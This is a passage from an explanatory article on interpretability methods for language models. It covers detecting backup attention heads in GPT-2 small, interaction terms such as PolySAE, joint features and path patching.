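where q is 1 if the main components work and 0 if they don't, and a is the backup's activation, which is 1 unless the researcher removes it. This is an OR gate. While q is 1, the backup's activation is multiplied by zero, so removing the backup changes nothing and the gradient of the logit with respect to a is also zero. An irrelevant component with an activation of 1 gives exactly the same three measurements: its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it.

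Removing the main components sets q to 0, so the logit equals a. Removing the backup now lowers the logit from 1 to 0, while removing the irrelevant component still has no effect. A score based only on the three measurements taken with the main components intact could not have distinguished the backup from the irrelevant component.

The proof concerns a perfectly dormant backup, but real backups are not fully dormant. In GPT-2 small, removing one backup reduced performance by an average of 0.05 with the main heads in place and 0.10 without them. The proof also doesn't rule out measurements that compare components with each other, such as whether they tend to be active on the same inputs.

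### How well it finds backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads outside the main set and checked where the eight known backup heads fell in the ranking. They scored the ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
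| Best gradient-based method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone | 0.758 |
| Activity correlated with the main heads | 0.93 |
| Same gradient-based method, change after the main heads are gone | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing the model before and after the main heads are removed, since a gradient-based score did almost as well when used for the same comparison. Despite an AUC of 0.941, the ranking still has many errors near the top. Only four of the top eight heads and six of the top 20 were known backups.

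The result depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing those sets instead gave an average AUC of 0.40. Changes in the final model's normalisation don't explain the result, because holding the scales fixed raised the AUC to 0.983.

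To test whether the top eight heads compensate, the researchers removed the main heads and held those eight at their original outputs, so they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the eight known backups were held fixed instead and 0.27 when random heads were. This is good evidence that the method finds heads that help compensate, including some outside the known list.

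The evidence that the method finds the same mechanism as the known backups is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed the main heads together with either the selected heads or the known backups, and the two resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average. They describe this as a close match, but the gap was only slightly larger, at 1.24, when they removed random heads instead of the selected ones. The match was better for the output probabilities as a whole.

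The ranking by correlated activity has a similar AUC without any intervention, so observation can list candidates with little compute. But removing the heads it selected gave a logit difference 1.79 away from the target, further than removing random heads did.

### Evidence from other tasks and models

Backup heads are known only for this one circuit, so Gong and colleagues tested the method indirectly elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, they removed four kinds of main heads on three versions of each task and measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair. The correlation between the method's ranking and this measure was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. The method therefore poorly predicts how much a particular head will compensate on a new task.

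They also tested eight models from outside the GPT-2 family. In each, they removed four heads that continue repeated sequences, plus ten more chosen by the method being tested. The ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation always did more damage when removed than ten chosen at random, averaging 6.7 times as much across model families. The best gradient-based method, which uses only the intact model, averaged 6.9 times as much.

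This test doesn't show that the method finds backups in those models, because the damage from removing heads is a poor measure of whether they are backups. In GPT-2 small, removing the main heads and the known backups left 71% of answers correct. That experiment didn't include ten-head selections, but removing the eight heads chosen by the gradient-based method left 18% correct, and none of the eight was a known backup.

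The method also requires the researcher to name the main components. In GPT-2 small, naming one of the three main heads was enough, with an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct set lowered the AUC to 0.74. A researcher who doesn't know which components matter must first find some of them by another method.

### Adding pair terms

Once the researcher knows which features interact, the simplest repair is to add a term for each interacting pair. Suppose that, in the earlier choice between "rue" and "street", French and Paris together give a logit difference of 6 instead of 4. With F and P equal to 1 when a feature is present and 0 otherwise, the formula is

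−4 + 7F + P + 2FP

French now adds 7 in texts that don't mention Paris and 9 in texts that do. This repair suits a short list of features with a few strong interactions, where each feature still means something on its own. Pair terms can work well even in a circuit with many backups. When Gong and colleagues used only the pair terms between each head and the three main heads, the AUC was 0.927, almost as high as with interactions of all orders. But pair terms can't fully describe an AND gate with three inputs.

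Another option is to learn the pair terms together with the features. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, extend the SAE's reconstruction of an activation vector to

h ≈ b + Σ z(i) d(i) + Σ z(i) z(j) d(i, j) + three-way terms

where d(i, j) is a direction that appears only when features i and j are both active. Their example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can give the company a feature of its own, which hides its relation to "star" and "coffee". Or it can use the two separate features, which would also be active in a text that merely mentions a star and some coffee. A pair term keeps both features and adds a direction for the combination.

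A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own direction. PolySAE instead gives every feature a short list of numbers u(i, r), typically 64 of them, and builds all the pair directions from 64 shared vectors c(r):

d(i, j) = Σ u(i, r) u(j, r) c(r)

In GPT-2 small, the pair and three-way terms add only about 3% to the number of parameters. Rende and colleagues found the same kind of saving in their simplified transformer. This saving is possible only if interactions follow common patterns.

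Koromilas and colleagues report that the strength of a learned interaction has a correlation of 0.06 with how often the two features occur together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE features. This supports the distinction between correlation in the data and interaction in the model, and means that a list of frequent pairs is a poor place to look for interactions. However, the comparison slightly favors the learned interactions, because covariance itself measures co-occurrence. Shared vectors also assign an interaction strength to pairs that rarely or never occur together, and the data provide little evidence of whether those strengths are right.

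The single features also classified texts better when used alone, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) about 8 percentage points higher on average than an ordinary SAE's features. A language model rated 70,000 of the learned pairs and judged 12% highly interpretable, so most pair terms won't provide a readable explanation.

There is less evidence that the pair terms describe how the model computes. Setting them to zero gives an ordinary SAE, so with ideal training they could not make the reconstruction worse. But the error was higher in seven of 12 comparisons, equal in two and lower in three. The researchers also steered GPT-2 small towards combined concepts and moved the target word up the ranking in 71% of cases. They did this by adding the two single-feature directions, so the experiment supports those directions more than the pair terms.

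PolySAE's terms describe activations, so a large pair term does not necessarily affect the logit difference of interest. The researcher has to measure that effect separately, as with a single feature.

### Defining a joint feature

For features that are either present or absent, replacing FP with a new feature, "a French text that mentions Paris", gives exactly the same logits. But calling the combination a feature also implies that the model represents it separately. To check this, the researcher can remove the direction thought to carry the joint feature and repeat the four runs. If the interaction contrast disappears, that direction carries the interaction, whereas if the contrast stays the same, the joint feature is only a convenient label for the combination.

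A joint feature is better when the combination has a meaning that its parts lack, as "Starbucks" does, or when the parts are inputs to an OR gate and all do the same job. For example, treating the 11 name-copying heads as one unit gives a single effect of 1.30, which is more informative than 11 small effects that add up to half as much. But a joint feature doesn't show what each part does, and adding one for every combination would soon make the list of features unreadable.

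### Tracing the causal graph

Sometimes neither repair is enough, because the interaction changes with the context or passes through several components. The researcher then has to trace which parts affect which. Ordinary patching can't do this alone, since changing one component changes everything after it. Path patching limits the change to a single receiving component, while all others keep their original input.

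Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching can't distinguish. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B takes A as input and strengthens or cancels A's effect. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement. The same method could show how a mention of Paris weakens a French feature. A researcher would change the Paris signal only where it enters the component that writes the French direction, then check whether the strength of that direction changes.

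They also work through an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising finds both words, the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the results of everything before it. A researcher who used only denoising would think that the neuron produces the completion alone. Path patching shows that the model needs three connections: from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron.

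Causal analysis takes the most work of the three repairs, but only it shows where the interaction happens. It is worth doing when someone plans to edit the model, because an edit in the wrong place may leave a backup path intact.

### Costs and unrealistic states

Measuring all 120 pairs among 16 features takes 137 runs per prompt, and measuring interactions of every order takes 65,536. Testing groups first can avoid many of these runs. For example, a researcher can use four runs to measure the interaction between one group of eight features and the other eight, which covers 64 pairs. If the interaction is large, the researcher can split the groups and test again. If it is near zero on every prompt, those pairs probably don't need separate tests, though interactions of opposite sign could still cancel.

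Interventions can put a model into states that never occur in use, and more runs don't solve this problem. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching between real prompts to zero or mean ablation, partly because it tends to produce less unusual activations. Trying weaker interventions and several replacement values also helps. Gong and colleagues found that the backups in GPT-2 small began to compensate when the main heads' outputs were reduced by only a quarter, and that their method worked with four different replacement values, so the self-repair isn't just a reaction to zeroing whole heads.

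Strongly correlated features make this problem worse. If two features always occur together in training, the model receives either both or neither. An AND gate, an OR gate and an ADDER gate can all give the same logits in those two cases, so the training loss is the same whichever one the model learns. Removing a single feature reveals which gate it learned. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing the gate, but the gate makes no difference to the model's output on ordinary text.
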